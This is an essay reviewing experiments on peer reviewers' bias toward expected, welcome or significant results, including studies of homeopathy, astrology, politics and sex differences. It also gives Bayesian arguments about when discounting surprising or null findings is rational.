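Ernst, Resch and Uher (1992) reversed Mahoney's design by sending the same paper to referees with opposite views. The paper supported transcutaneous electrical nerve stimulation, in which a device passes a mild current through the skin to relieve pain. According to Lee and colleagues' survey of bias in peer review, referees who had published work in favour of the treatment judged the paper more favourably than those who had published against it.

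A referee's publications are much better evidence of their opinion than the journal they review for. However, the experimenters could not randomly assign referees to a side, so doctors who doubt electrical stimulation may be harsh about everything they read. A second paper reporting that the treatment had failed would have tested this, because referees who are harsh about everything would have marked it down too.

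Ernst and colleagues suspected that this kind of bias exists throughout science and could suppress unorthodox views and preserve outdated ones. They advised editors to invite referees with differing opinions. This seems sensible, though editors who do so will probably have to decide between conflicting reports more often.

Koehler tested people on both sides of a question, using reports that supported each side. In the first part of his research, a laboratory experiment, 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with their prior beliefs. The difference was larger among those with stronger beliefs. A general preference for one kind of result would not produce that pattern.

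The second part was a postal survey about extrasensory perception, which Ersby (2013) describes in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, a blog post on parapsychology. Koehler took names from parapsychological and sceptical organisations and wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. About 38% of the parapsychologists (roughly 74 people) and 30% of the sceptics (roughly 39) replied.

Each respondent evaluated a hypothetical ganzfeld experiment, in which a "receiver", cut off from ordinary sights and sounds, tries to identify an image that a "sender" elsewhere is concentrating on. Koehler varied whether the experiment had found evidence of telepathy and how good its methods were. The better and worse versions differed, for example, in how the experimenters had randomised the choice of images, how they had kept sender and receiver apart, and whether the judges knew the right answers.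 Respondents then answered nine questions on a seven-point scale.

Sceptics and parapsychologists both gave better ratings to experiments that agreed with them, which rules out the explanation still open for Mahoney's experiment, that one version looked odd. The preference was stronger among sceptics, but this difference deserves little weight because it was only marginally significant (p < 0.10) and only about ten sceptics rated each version of the report. The low response rate is a bigger worry, because people who answer a survey about telepathy probably have stronger feelings about the subject than people who don't, and Koehler's laboratory results suggest that strong beliefs enlarge the preference.

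Koehler also invited written comments. Most were negative whatever the quality of the experiment, and the better experiments did not attract significantly fewer criticisms. The sceptics' comments were less harsh about the good experiments than the bad ones, whereas the parapsychologists criticised both equally. Ersby finds this odd, given how strongly the results had influenced the sceptics' ratings, and suggests that the sceptics could not justify their low marks in detail. That would fit Koehler's finding that agreement affected general judgements of a report more than specific ones.

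Koehler and Mahoney differ on where the preference comes from. *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning* reports that Koehler's graduate students were generous to the reports they agreed with and not especially harsh to the others. Mahoney's recommendations suggest that referees penalised the contrary paper but did not favour the supportive one. They could both be right, because the two tasks were different. A referee's job is to find fault, but a behaviourist reviewing a paper may assume it is sound until an unwelcome result makes them recheck the methods. A student rating a short report has less reason to look for faults.

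Either way, the paper that agrees with its reader comes out ahead. The distinction matters more to an editor, because a harsh report at least contains criticisms that the editor can check, while an overgenerous one may leave out the very problem the editor needs to know about. (Koehler did not conclude that every such preference is irrational.)

### When the whole subject is suspect

Referees can also object to a treatment or a theory before they reach any results. Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000), in *A randomized controlled study of reviewer bias against an unconventional therapy*, wrote a report of an invented trial of an appetite suppressant. In one version the treatment was hydroxycitrate, which they classed as orthodox, and in the other it was homeopathic sulphur. The rest of the report was identical. They assigned 398 reviewers at random to one version or the other, having found them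 through searches of Medline, a database of medical research, as Ernst explains in *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?*

The team took care to make the paper believable. The journalist Geoff Watts reported in *Times Higher Education* that Garrow used the headed notepaper of a nutrition journal he edited. The team also invented a research institute in Vienna, giving it a name shared by so many Austrian institutes that nobody could be sure it didn't exist. One of Garrow's regular reviewers became suspicious when he learned that colleagues had received slightly different versions of what seemed to be the same paper.

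Reviewers rated the homeopathic version as significantly less important. They also scored eight features of the paper, including its methodology, discussion and reliability, but the versions did not differ significantly on any of them. Watts compares the result to a gut dislike for which the reviewers could find no specific grounds. The result resembles Koehler's finding about general and specific judgements, but differs from those of Mahoney and Emerson, whose referees marked down identical methods.

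The eight non-significant differences don't rule out small effects. Importance was one of the main outcomes, so the result for it is more secure than if the team had picked it out of the nine ratings afterwards.

Saul Green, in *Biased Reviewers?*, objected that the study ignored whether the unconventional treatment made scientific sense as a remedy for obesity. He has a point, because homeopaths dilute their ingredients so heavily that often almost nothing is left, which gives reviewers a reason to doubt the trial. But it's a poor reason for a low score on this scale, which ran from "trivial even if true" to a major contribution to knowledge. If homeopathic sulphur did suppress appetite, that would be a more important discovery than another conventional diet drug. Doubt about whether the finding was true belonged under reliability, where the reviewers scored the two versions about equally.

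Garrow was surprised that the overall ratings differed so little. He thought that a well-run trial of an unconventional treatment would have a good chance of acceptance, and that few such trials appear in orthodox journals because few people do them. The experiment gives some support to the first claim, at least for a paper with methods as sound as those he and his colleagues invented, but it can't show why so few such trials appear.

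In 1970, Goodstein and Brazis gave psychologists one of two nearly identical abstracts of a study of astrology, a subject they assumed their readers doubted. Psychologists who read that the study had not supported astrology rated it as better designed than those who read that it had. Because astrology was the only subject, the experimenters could not tell whether psychologists would also have favoured a similar null result in ordinary psychology.

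Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010), in *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, added an ordinary subject for comparison. They recruited 711 psychologists online and gave each person one of twelve abstracts, about 59 people per abstract. Every abstract described an attempt to predict 40 kinds of behaviour, such as drinking alcohol or being willing to share money. Half the abstracts used horoscopes for this, and half used the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits.

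The abstracts also varied in quality and outcome. The best astrological study had 187 students and three astrologers whose judgements agreed well, and the worst had 27 students and one astrologer. The main astrological factors significantly predicted 15 of the 40 behaviours in the versions that favoured astrology, and 2, the number expected by chance at the 5% level, in the versions that went against it.

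Psychologists rated the quality of the astrological research higher when it failed to support astrology, which was in effect a null result. In most experiments on statistical significance, the significant result could also have been the one that referees expected, so both preferences could have favoured it. Here the two preferences conflicted, and the psychologists favoured the result that matched their beliefs. The preference for significant results may therefore disappear or reverse when referees think that the effect doesn't exist.

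The weakest abstract in favour of astrology describes correlations as low as 0.23 as significant, but with 27 students a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant at the 5% level. A psychologist who noticed this had a good reason to give the abstract a low mark. The weakest abstract against astrology contains the same kind of mistake, but correcting it would only strengthen the conclusion. The comparison with personality research solves this problem to the extent that the personality abstracts contained the same mistake.

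### What happens when researchers ask about belief

Unlike Mahoney, and unlike Resch and colleagues, Hergovich and colleagues asked their participants about the belief relevant to the experiment, in this case belief in astrology. However, their main result compares one abstract with another and treats all psychologists as doubters. Comparing believers with doubters would be a better test, but it would need a good number of psychologists who believe in astrology.

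In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict how a study would turn out before reading the report. Those whose predictions the study confirmed rated its methodology more positively and found its results more obvious, important and interesting.

This is the clearest evidence that the preference follows the individual's belief, because participants made a prediction beforehand and nobody had to infer their beliefs from a job or a membership list. But they were not refereeing for a journal, and making the prediction may have enlarged the effect if people dislike being wrong about something they have just predicted.

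There is some evidence that training doesn't weaken this preference. In the conference poster *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) compared how undergraduates and psychological scientists evaluated hypothetical studies. Beliefs about the hypothesis influenced both groups, and influenced the scientists more. But the scientists were better judges in another respect, since only graduate students and faculty recognised when an experiment's results were weak. Expertise may improve people's judgement of evidence but also give them firmer opinions about which hypotheses are true, which could explain why beliefs influenced the scientists more.

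The preference still appears when researchers ask people what they believe, so it doesn't depend on Mahoney's guess about behaviourists. The evidence about its size in actual refereeing is much weaker. None of the three experiments that asked about beliefs had people referee what they thought was a real submission. The experiments that used apparently real submissions inferred the referees' beliefs from a journal's reviewer list, published work or the conventions of medicine. Beyond Mahoney's 26 reviews, there is still little evidence of how much a contrary result hurts a full manuscript, and those reviews are compatible with a negligible effect or a very large one.

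## Preference for politically and socially welcome conclusions

A referee can expect a finding and still dislike it. For example, a criminologist may think prison is cruel and want shorter sentences, but still expect longer sentences to reduce burglary, because burglars can't break into houses while in prison. She would expect a study to find less burglary after longer sentences, but she would prefer the surprising result that burglary rose, because it suits her values. If she rates a study with the surprising result higher, her values are a more likely reason than her beliefs about burglary.

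Experimenters have rarely asked referees both which result they expected and which they wanted, so most of the evidence on political preferences could also reflect a preference for results that confirm the referee's theory. Several of the best-known findings also come from ratings by members of the public, who may not judge research as referees do.

### Scientists rating politically charged studies

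Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz (1975), in *Publish or Politic*, sent psychologists a short report that compared the psychological well-being of student activists with that of other students. They made a second version by swapping every mention of activists and non-activists in the results and discussion, which reversed which group was healthier. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe the activists as students who had occupied a campus building and report that left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly higher when the activists were the healthier group.

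Abramowitz and colleagues concluded only that politics sometimes biases referees' verdicts on whether to publish, and found little sign of bias in their ratings on specific criteria of scientific quality. Koehler's scientists and the reviewers of the homeopathic diet trial also showed a clearer preference in a general judgement than in detailed ones. Abramowitz's referees thought they were helping to test a new evaluation form, so they may have taken less care over the verdict than they would with a real submission.

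The experiment compared more liberal psychologists with less liberal ones, who in the 1970s were not necessarily conservative. It therefore provides little evidence about how right-wing referees treat findings they dislike.

In a more recent experiment, *Ideological biases in research evaluations?*, Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud (2022) asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate invented research on relations between majorities and minorities, a subject on which one side dominates. The main invented study, according to Finseraas's slides for a talk, *Ideologiske skjevheter i (trygde)forskningen?*, was a randomised trial of meetings between ethnic Norwegians and newly arrived refugees. The meetings made people's attitudes more liberal in one version and less liberal in the other. The researchers rated the trial as better and more important when attitudes became more liberal.

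They also evaluated a study of robots in elderly care, and its conclusion made no difference to their ratings. Finseraas and colleagues included it as a topic without political associations. But few researchers are likely to have had a firm expectation about the robots, whereas many social scientists believe that contact reduces prejudice. A preference for expected results would produce the same contrast. (The robot study was also qualitative, so the two studies differed in method as well as in politics.)

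According to Finseraas, 82% of Norwegian social scientists support one of four left-of-centre parties, compared with 44% of the electorate. An average over such a group mostly reflects the preferences of the left. Conservative researchers might have the opposite preference, but this average can't show whether they do.

Political sensitivity can also stop a study before it has results to referee. Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985) sent invented proposals for research on hiring discrimination to about 150 university ethics boards, the committees that approve research on human participants. The proposals treated participants identically but differed in political sensitivity. Some were designed to detect discrimination against minorities and women, some against white men, and others against groups such as short or obese people. The boards were about twice as likely to reject the politically sensitive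 proposals as the others.

The boards were wary of research on discrimination against minorities as well as against white men, so a wish to avoid controversy may explain much of this. An ethics board has some reason to consider the harm a study could do to people outside it, but a referee judging soundness does not. Questions that a board blocks also never produce papers for referees to judge.

### Findings about men and women

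In *The Quality of Evidence Revealing Subtle Gender Biases in Science*, Handley, Brown and colleagues (2015) studied a subject in which scientists have a personal stake. They showed people the abstract of an experiment in which science faculty had judged a male job applicant more competent and hireable than an identical female one. According to Inside Higher Ed, the samples were two groups from the American public, of 205 and 303 people, and 205 faculty members at Montana State University.

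Men rated the research less favourably than women did, both among the public and among faculty. The Conversation's *Men and women biased about studies of STEM gender bias* reports that the gap was especially large among faculty in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Handley, the lead author, suggested that men in these fields may see such evidence as a threat to their own opportunities and probably discount it without realising.

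Handley and colleagues describe the result as a relative reluctance among men to accept the evidence. The reluctance can only be called relative, because the faculty all read an abstract that had found bias, and a gap between men and women could equally mean that women were generous to it. Expectations could also explain the gap. A woman who has seen female colleagues passed over may find the abstract's conclusion unsurprising, while a man who has never noticed this may suspect a flaw. The experimenters would have needed an independent measure of the quality of the study in the abstract to tell which group was further from a fair rating.

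Stewart-Williams, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Reactions to male-favouring versus female-favouring sex differences*, tested whether members of the public simply favour research that flatters their own sex. They gave 492 Western participants an invented popular-science article about a difference between the sexes. In its four versions, men drew better, women drew better, women lied more, or men lied more.

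In an earlier study, people reacted less positively to findings on sex differences that favoured men. *People react more positively to female- than to male-favoring sex differences* (Stewart-Williams, Wong and colleagues, 2022) reports a direct replication. Two further studies in *Reactions to research on sex differences* (2022), with 778 participants in total, also varied the sex of the lead researcher. In both, men as well as women reacted less positively when the finding favoured men. In PsyPost's *New study unpacks why society reacts negatively to male-favoring research*, Stewart-Williams says that people also judge research favouring men to be of lower quality. He thinks a key reason is that they expect it to harm women more than research favouring women harms men.

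The men in these studies seem to have acted against the interest of their own sex, while those in Handley's experiments may have protected it, possibly because a man loses nothing if women draw better but may think he will lose something if universities start to correct a bias in hiring. Nobody has shown this, and the experiments differ in too many other ways for us to tell from comparing them.

*Protective attitudes towards females*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Nottingham, found that people with liberal views reacted even less positively than others to findings that favoured men. Winegard, Clark and colleagues (2018) report in *Equalitarianism* that, for both race and sex, the more liberal their participants were, the less credible they found a claim that a privileged group scored higher on some valued trait.

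In two of their studies, Winegard and colleagues had the same people judge both the claim and its reverse, and found that the order affected the ratings. They infer that liberals think they ought to judge the two claims alike, because otherwise liberals would have rated them differently whichever came first. But people also like to appear consistent, so someone with a good reason to rate the claims differently might hide the difference after seeing both.

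None of these studies of flattering and unflattering sex differences used referees as participants, and liking a magazine article is very different from recommending a manuscript.

### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

Political preferences can affect a study before a referee sees it. Borjas and Breznau reanalysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to test the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social welfare programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, with effects ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

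Pro-immigration teams tended to find that immigration raised support for welfare, while anti-immigration teams tended to find that it lowered support. After adjustment for the teams' disciplines, skills and experience, the gap between their estimated effects was 0.085 points (standard error 0.031). Borjas and Breznau trace about two thirds of that gap to combinations of five choices, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals.

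This is one of the few studies whose participants stated both a preference about policy and a belief about the hypothesis. The gap stayed about the same when Borjas and Breznau also adjusted for the belief, which suggests that it reflects what the researchers wanted as well as what they expected. However, this interpretation assumes that a pro-immigration researcher wants immigration to raise support for welfare. In a comment under statsandsociety's blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a reader objects that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce that support.

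Four or five participants from other teams also refereed each design, rating it from a written description of the model and its variables without seeing its results or knowing whose it was. On a standardised scale, the average rating was 0.35 for moderate teams' designs, 0.03 for anti-immigration teams' and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams'.

The estimates alone show only that committed teams made different choices. The ratings show that other researchers thought those choices were worse. The referees can't have been reacting to an unwelcome result, because they never saw the results. Some may have guessed from a design which way its result would go. But the pro-immigration designs scored lowest, and political favouritism should have helped them, because the experiment had 31 pro-immigration teams and only 9 anti-immigration ones.

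A low rating might reflect an unconventional design more than poor quality. Every team began by reproducing an earlier study that found no effect, and referees may have preferred designs that stayed close to it. Borjas and Breznau raise this possibility and acknowledge that an unconventional design could be nearer the truth.

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute whether the teams' politics affected their estimates at all. They reproduced the published numbers but argue that these depend on a coding error. Without adjustment, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is only 0.033 points, but it becomes large when the analysis compares teams with the same mix of disciplines. Under Borjas and Breznau's coding, four teams had a mix that no other team shared, so their 80 estimates in effect dropped out of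 the comparison. Those estimates went against the hypothesis, and when Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to include them, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that there was any coding error and stand by their conclusions. Of the 883 models in their paper, 88% gave an effect of ideology with p below 0.10. According to statsandsociety, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found a significant effect in only three, all close to the one Borjas and Breznau preferred. The two sides disagree so sharply because each chose its own set of models. Borjas and Breznau combined the specifications in their own tables, while Auspurg and Brüderl varied how to code disciplines and whether to adjust for them.

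The link between politics and estimates is too weak to rely on, because the result can depend on how four of the 71 teams are treated. The coding of disciplines doesn't affect the peer ratings in the same way, because the differences in ratings appear in the raw averages. But if the committed teams didn't reach different results, their lower ratings are no longer evidence that politics led them to use worse designs to get a welcome answer.

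### Whether political preferences distort whole fields

Critics of political bias in social science argue that nearly everyone in the field is on the same side, so referees' political preferences, even if modest, don't cancel out. Duarte, Crawford and colleagues (2015), in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*, cite surveys in which 84% of American psychologists called themselves liberal and 8% conservative. They argue that in such a field nobody is left to notice when political values shape a question or a measure.

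Duarte and colleagues give the example of a study of the "denial of environmental realities". The researchers measured denial by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as the claim that the earth has plenty of natural resources if we learn how to develop them. Duarte and colleagues object that someone who agrees may just be optimistic about technology and need not be denying any fact.

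Honeycutt and Jussim (2020), in *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research*, extend the argument to who becomes a social scientist, which findings researchers cite, and which ideas they suppress. They were responding to an article by Clark and Winegard, who argue that social scientists treat equality between groups as a sacred value and are therefore too sceptical of findings that seem to threaten it. Honeycutt and Jussim list several conclusions that they think psychologists accepted too early, all of which flattered liberals or supported liberal views on inequality. One was that conservatives are more prejudiced than liberals.

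Jussim and colleagues (2023) guess that scepticism starts to fail on political topics when the left outnumbers the right by about three to one, but they call the figure speculative and have no data for it. Duarte and colleagues think the lack of political diversity doesn't threaten specific studies in many, perhaps most, areas of social psychology, and they don't suggest that most studies are flawed even in politically charged areas.

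A list of errors that all favour one side is weak evidence if its compilers were looking for errors on that side. A better test is to take studies chosen for some other reason and check whether those with liberal conclusions hold up less well. Reinero, Wills and colleagues (2020) did this in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* They took 194 psychology articles whose findings others had tried to replicate, and had people from across the political spectrum rate each article's slant. The raters were psychology doctoral students in one study and an online sample of Americans in the other.

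The team included people who expected different answers, among them Jarret Crawford, who had also worked with Duarte and Jussim on the 2015 article. They settled their analysis plan before working with the data, as they explain in Scientific American's *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*.

If referees hold studies to a lower standard when they like the conclusions, published findings with a liberal slant should fail to replicate more often than those with a conservative slant. Reinero and colleagues found no evidence of this, but they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even if the articles had divided evenly into liberal and conservative, and half of them had replicated, chance could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points in the replication rates. PsyPost's *Political slant of psychological research does not appear to affect study replicability*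 notes that the articles were also limited to those with replication data, so they didn't represent the whole field.

Replication cannot test the complaint about measures. Repeating the study of environmental denial with the same questionnaire may well produce the same correlations, but Duarte and colleagues would still say that the questions don't measure denial. Replication also cannot count the studies that nobody ran or that referees kept out of print. So Reinero and colleagues' result counts against the claim that psychology journals publish many weak findings because liberals like them, but it does little to weaken the rest of the critics' case.

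They did find preliminary signs that articles with a strong slant in either direction were less likely to replicate. The British Psychological Society puts the reduction at 34% using the students' ratings of slant but only 6% using the public's, so the size of the effect depends heavily on who rates the slant. Similarly, peer reviewers in the immigration experiment gave lower marks to the designs of committed teams on both sides. If strong political commitment does make research worse, a referee who wants to guard against it should be as suspicious of a study whose conclusions they like as of any other.

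## When it is rational to doubt an unwelcome or null result

A referee who scores a paper lower because of its result may be reasoning correctly, since a surprising result can be a sign of a mistake. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the reasonable amount of suspicion. That amount can be large, but it doesn't excuse everything referees do.

### Why a surprising result can point to a flaw

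The argument begins with the fact that part of a study's quality is hidden from referees. A methods section can describe how a laboratory randomised its animals, but it won't mention that an assistant mixed up two cages if nobody noticed. The argument also assumes that sound studies usually find the truth and unsound ones find it less often. So if a referee already has good reason to expect one answer, the opposite answer is a sign that something may have gone wrong.

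Take the referee who has argued that a songbird steers by the sun, and suppose the evidence justifies her in being 90% sure. From the methods section alone, she would give a new study a 70% chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer 95% of the time, and an unsound one might as well toss a coin. If 10,000 studies fitted this description, they would divide like this:

| | Result against the sun | Result for the sun |
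|---|---|---|
| Sound study, bird uses the sun | 315 | 5,985 |
| Sound study, bird doesn't | 665 | 35 |
| Unsound study, bird uses the sun | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Unsound study, bird doesn't | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 2,480 | 7,520 |

If the new study contradicts her belief, she should lower her estimate of its soundness from 0.70 to about 0.40, because only 980 of the 2,480 studies with that result are sound. If it agrees with her, she should raise the estimate to about 0.80. She can therefore be right to think one study twice as likely to be sound as another with an identical methods section. A contradictory result should also lower her confidence that the bird uses the sun from 0.90 to about 0.67, because the bird does so in 1,665 of the 2,480 cases.

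All this depends on her having grounds for her belief. If she were undecided about the bird, neither result would change her estimate of the study's soundness. If she were 60% sure, the estimate would be about 0.66 after a contrary result and 0.73 after an agreeing one. A referee who is 90% sure out of loyalty to a theory, rather than because of evidence, will get the wrong answer from the same calculation.

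The assumption that unsound studies are coin tosses is more doubtful. Researchers who drop disappointing analyses are often hoping to confirm an accepted theory. If unsound studies favour the sun 90% of the time, whatever the bird does, then a result against the sun raises the study's chance of being sound from 0.70 to 0.77, because an unsound study would probably have favoured it. Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks whether a result that refutes a theory its authors believe in should carry the same weight as one that supports it, and on these numbers it should carry more.

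Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, stress the importance of optimal models for measuring bias, because their predictions can differ from an experimenter's intuitions. In the songbird example, studies with identical methods call for different estimates of soundness, though many people would guess that the estimates should be the same.

### What the argument doesn't excuse

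The estimate of 0.40 applies to the whole study, including the unreported parts, so it gives the referee no reason to change her opinion of the reported methods. If the arena was well designed and the sample large enough when the birds followed the sun, both are just as good when the birds follow the magnetic field. Mahoney's and Emerson's referees gave identical methods sections different marks, and the defence works for them only if they took "methodology" to mean everything the team did, reported or not, as some may have. Even so, a referee would help more by scoring the reported design as she finds it and writing separately that the result makes her suspect the wiring, so that the authors can check it.

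She also has to change her mind a little. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, give the example of a manager who has heard from a dozen colleagues that an employee is doing a bad job. One more colleague then calls him very capable. The manager can reasonably conclude that this colleague is a poor judge, or saw an untypical piece of work, but should still think slightly better of the employee than before. In their model, a person moves some fraction of the way from the old belief towards the evidence:

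new belief = old belief + (evidence − old belief) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

Here σ₀² measures how unsure the person was beforehand, and σ₁² measures how noisy the evidence is. The fraction may be tiny, but it is above zero unless the person was already certain or the evidence is uninformative.

Small changes in confidence also add up. In the songbird example, another independent study against the sun hypothesis would lower the referee's confidence in it from 0.67 to about 0.32, and one more would lower it to about 0.10. A referee who recommends rejecting each study and then forgets about it would still be at 0.90, as would any readers who never saw the rejected papers.

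A referee can easily discount the same study twice. After seeing the result, she decides that the study is only 40% likely to be sound. If she then uses that figure to update her belief in the sun theory, she may end up at 81%. But the 40% already reflects her confidence in the theory. The correct calculation starts from 70%, her estimate of the study's soundness before she saw the result, and gives 67%.

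The same mistake is harder to notice when two people make it between them. Suppose the editor has read the same literature and is also 90% sure of the sun theory. The referee reports that the study is about 40% likely to be sound, an estimate that already takes the surprising result into account. The editor assumes the estimate reflects only the methods and lowers it to about 15% because the result is surprising. The surprising result should multiply the study's odds of being sound by 0.28 once, but the referee and editor have each applied that factor. If two referees report the same doubt, and the editor treats their reports as independent and then adds his own doubt, the estimate falls to about 5%, even though the only evidence against the study is still one surprising result.

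An editor could avoid this by asking the referee what she thought of the study before she saw the results. On most forms the referee gives a single score, so the editor has to guess how much it reflects her opinion about the bird.

### Whether the order of the evidence should matter

Philosophers have studied a more extreme way of discounting evidence because of the conclusion it supports. Someone who justifiably believes that the death penalty deters murder can infer that any evidence against deterrence is misleading, and so seems to have no reason to heed it. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, calls this Kripkean dogmatism, after Saul Kripke, who posed the puzzle. Kelly accepts Gilbert Harman's solution that the new evidence may remove the person's justification for the belief, in which case they are no longer justified in calling the evidence misleading.

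In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies with opposite conclusions, and each side found more fault with the study that went against it. The experimenters thought it reasonable in itself to give more credence to studies that fit what one already knows, and held that people go wrong only if they were too sure to begin with. The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that this would let the order of the evidence decide what people should believe. Someone who reads the favourable studies first will discount the unfavourable ones, and someone who reads them in the reverse order will do the opposite, even though both have read the same studies.

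Bayesian discounting is still rational despite this objection, but only if the referee also reconsiders what she has already accepted. Suppose she starts undecided about the songbird, reads a study that favours the sun, and then reads an equally good one that doesn't. She should end up undecided again and think each study about 50% likely to be sound, which means lowering her estimate for the older one from 70%. She would reach the same estimates if she read the two in reverse order. Reconsidering the older study is hard in peer review, because the referee has been asked about the new paper and the older one is already in print, so she will probably doubt only the new one.

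In the songbird example, a reasonable referee could become more confident in her own view after reading a contrary study only if she thought the study more likely to be wrong than right. But Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that this can also happen when people disagree about something else that affects the evidence.

In one model of the death penalty experiment, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't, and each thinks that most experts disagree with them. Both assume that 90% of studies find the truth when the experts are right, but that when the experts are wrong, their prejudices distort the research so badly that the results are coin tosses. Alice and Bob then read one study on each side. Conflicting results are more likely if the studies are coin tosses than if 90% of them find the truth,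 so both become surer that the experts are wrong, and therefore surer of their own views. Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 0.80 to about 0.88, and Bob's falls from 0.20 to about 0.12.

Jern and colleagues don't claim that people in the experiment reasoned like this, only that the results can't rule it out. When they filled in the probabilities at random in models that allow beliefs to move apart, this happened in between 5% and 12% of trials. The model also gives little help to a referee with one contrary paper to judge, since a single study against deterrence would lower Alice's belief to about 0.67. (They have another model, for a 1975 experiment on religious belief, in which a single piece of evidence drives people apart. It needs people whose world views lead them to expect different evidence if the belief is true.)

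People's beliefs may not even move apart in such experiments. Gerber and Green point out that Lord, Ross and Lepper asked people afterwards how their views had changed. Miller and colleagues (1993) instead measured opinions before and after, and found no polarisation.

### Searching harder for errors

Kelly notes that people usually pay more attention to evidence against their views than to evidence for them, and that the flaws they find are often real. He imagines Cebes, a character from Plato, who doubts that human beings have immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. If Cebes rejects the argument just because he thinks its conclusion is false, he is being dogmatic. But suppose his doubt makes him examine the argument unusually closely, and he finds that one of its terms changes meaning halfway through. His objection is then as good as it would be if a believer in immortality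 had raised it.

It makes sense for a referee with limited time to search harder for flaws in surprising papers. If a hard search exposes 60% of unsound studies, it would find a flaw in about 36% of the papers against the sun and only 12% of the papers for it. Kelly compares this to the way scientists work harder to explain anomalies than to explain observations that fit their theories. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) takes him to be committed to the view that selective scrutiny is rational. His position is a little more guarded, because he treats how much effort to spend as a practical question, separate from how confident to be afterwards.

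An editor can't directly compare a referee's scores if the referee reads papers that disagree with her more closely. Suppose a routine reading exposes 30% of unsound studies and a closer one exposes 60%. If the journal rejects every paper in which she finds a flaw and prints the rest, it will print 70% of the unsound papers that agree with her and 40% of those that don't. Her lists of errors aren't comparable either, because a closer reading finds more errors. This may partly explain why Emerson's referees reported more of the planted errors in the null version.

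If a referee searches hard for flaws in a surprising paper and finds none, the paper deserves more trust. In the songbird example, its chance of being sound would rise from 0.40 to about 0.62. But an editor can take this into account only if the referee reports how hard she looked.

Kelly thinks that people who know about this habit should be somewhat less confident in the beliefs it protects. This applies to the referee in the Bayesian defence, because her 90% comes partly from a literature that earlier referees may have checked just as unevenly. If so, the 90% is too high, and she is discounting contrary studies too much.

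### Whether null results teach less

A different defence leaves soundness aside. Journals have limited space, so perhaps referees prefer significant results because readers learn more from them.

In *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, Frankel and Kasy (2022) consider a journal that aims to inform people about a policy-relevant question. They conclude that it should publish extreme results, meaning those that move beliefs enough to justify the space. They measure extremeness from the effect people expected beforehand, which need not be zero.

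How far a result moves readers depends on what they expected. Chopra and colleagues described a study of student grants to a group of economists. In one version, experts had forecast that the share completing a degree would rise by 5.7 percentage points, and the standard deviation of their forecasts was 3.2. If readers share these expectations, Gerber and Green's formula puts their new belief at about 3.2 points after the null result and 6.2 after the significant one. The null result moves them by 2.5 points and the significant result by only 0.5. If the grant is worth its cost only when the effect exceeds 4 points, the null result changes the policy and the significant one does not. With the low forecast of 0.2 points, the significant result moves readers much further than the null result does. Yet Chopra's respondents expected journals to be hardest on null results when experts had forecast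 a large effect.

Frankel and Kasy add that precise null results may be worth publishing once future studies are taken into account. They also acknowledge that if a journal chooses papers by their findings, readers can no longer take the printed confidence intervals at face value, because they never see the estimates the journal left out. Their 2018 working paper notes that standard statistical inference stays valid only if the journal ignores the findings, though it may still select on a study's design. In an article by the American Economic Association, Frankel presents the work as a warning to reformers that if a gatekeeper must direct readers' attention, highlighting surprising studies does some good. In *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, Kasy (2021) considers giving different parts of the publication system different jobs, so that one journal might publish what is useful and another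 might publish without regard to results.

A surprising result is less likely to be sound, but more worth knowing if it is sound. In the songbird example, the contrary study moves the referee's belief by 0.23 and the agreeing study by only 0.08, even after she allows for the chance of a flaw. She could reasonably rate the contrary study lower for soundness and higher for importance.

How much a null result should change a reader's belief also depends on the study's statistical power. The reading trial with 200 pupils has about 81% power if the programme adds 6 points. Suppose a reader thinks the programme either adds 6 points or does nothing. If she starts out 50% sure that it works, a significant result raises her confidence to 94% and a null result lowers it to 17%. If she starts out 90% sure, a significant result raises her confidence only to 99%, while a null result lowers it to 64%.

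This second case may be common. Chopra and colleagues cite Abadie's *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics* (2020) as showing that a failure to reject the null hypothesis is very informative in many settings. If hardly anyone believed beforehand that an effect was exactly zero, readers learn little from a study that rejects zero and much more from a large study that can't distinguish the effect from zero.

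A null result from a low-powered trial is only weak evidence against an effect. If the true gain is either 3 points or zero, the trial has 29% power to detect it, and a null result lowers an undecided reader's probability of a gain only from 0.50 to 0.43. But a referee who objects to the sample size when the result is null should also object when it is significant. The estimate must be about 4.2 points or more to reach significance, so if the true gain is 3 points, a significant result overstates it by at least 40%.

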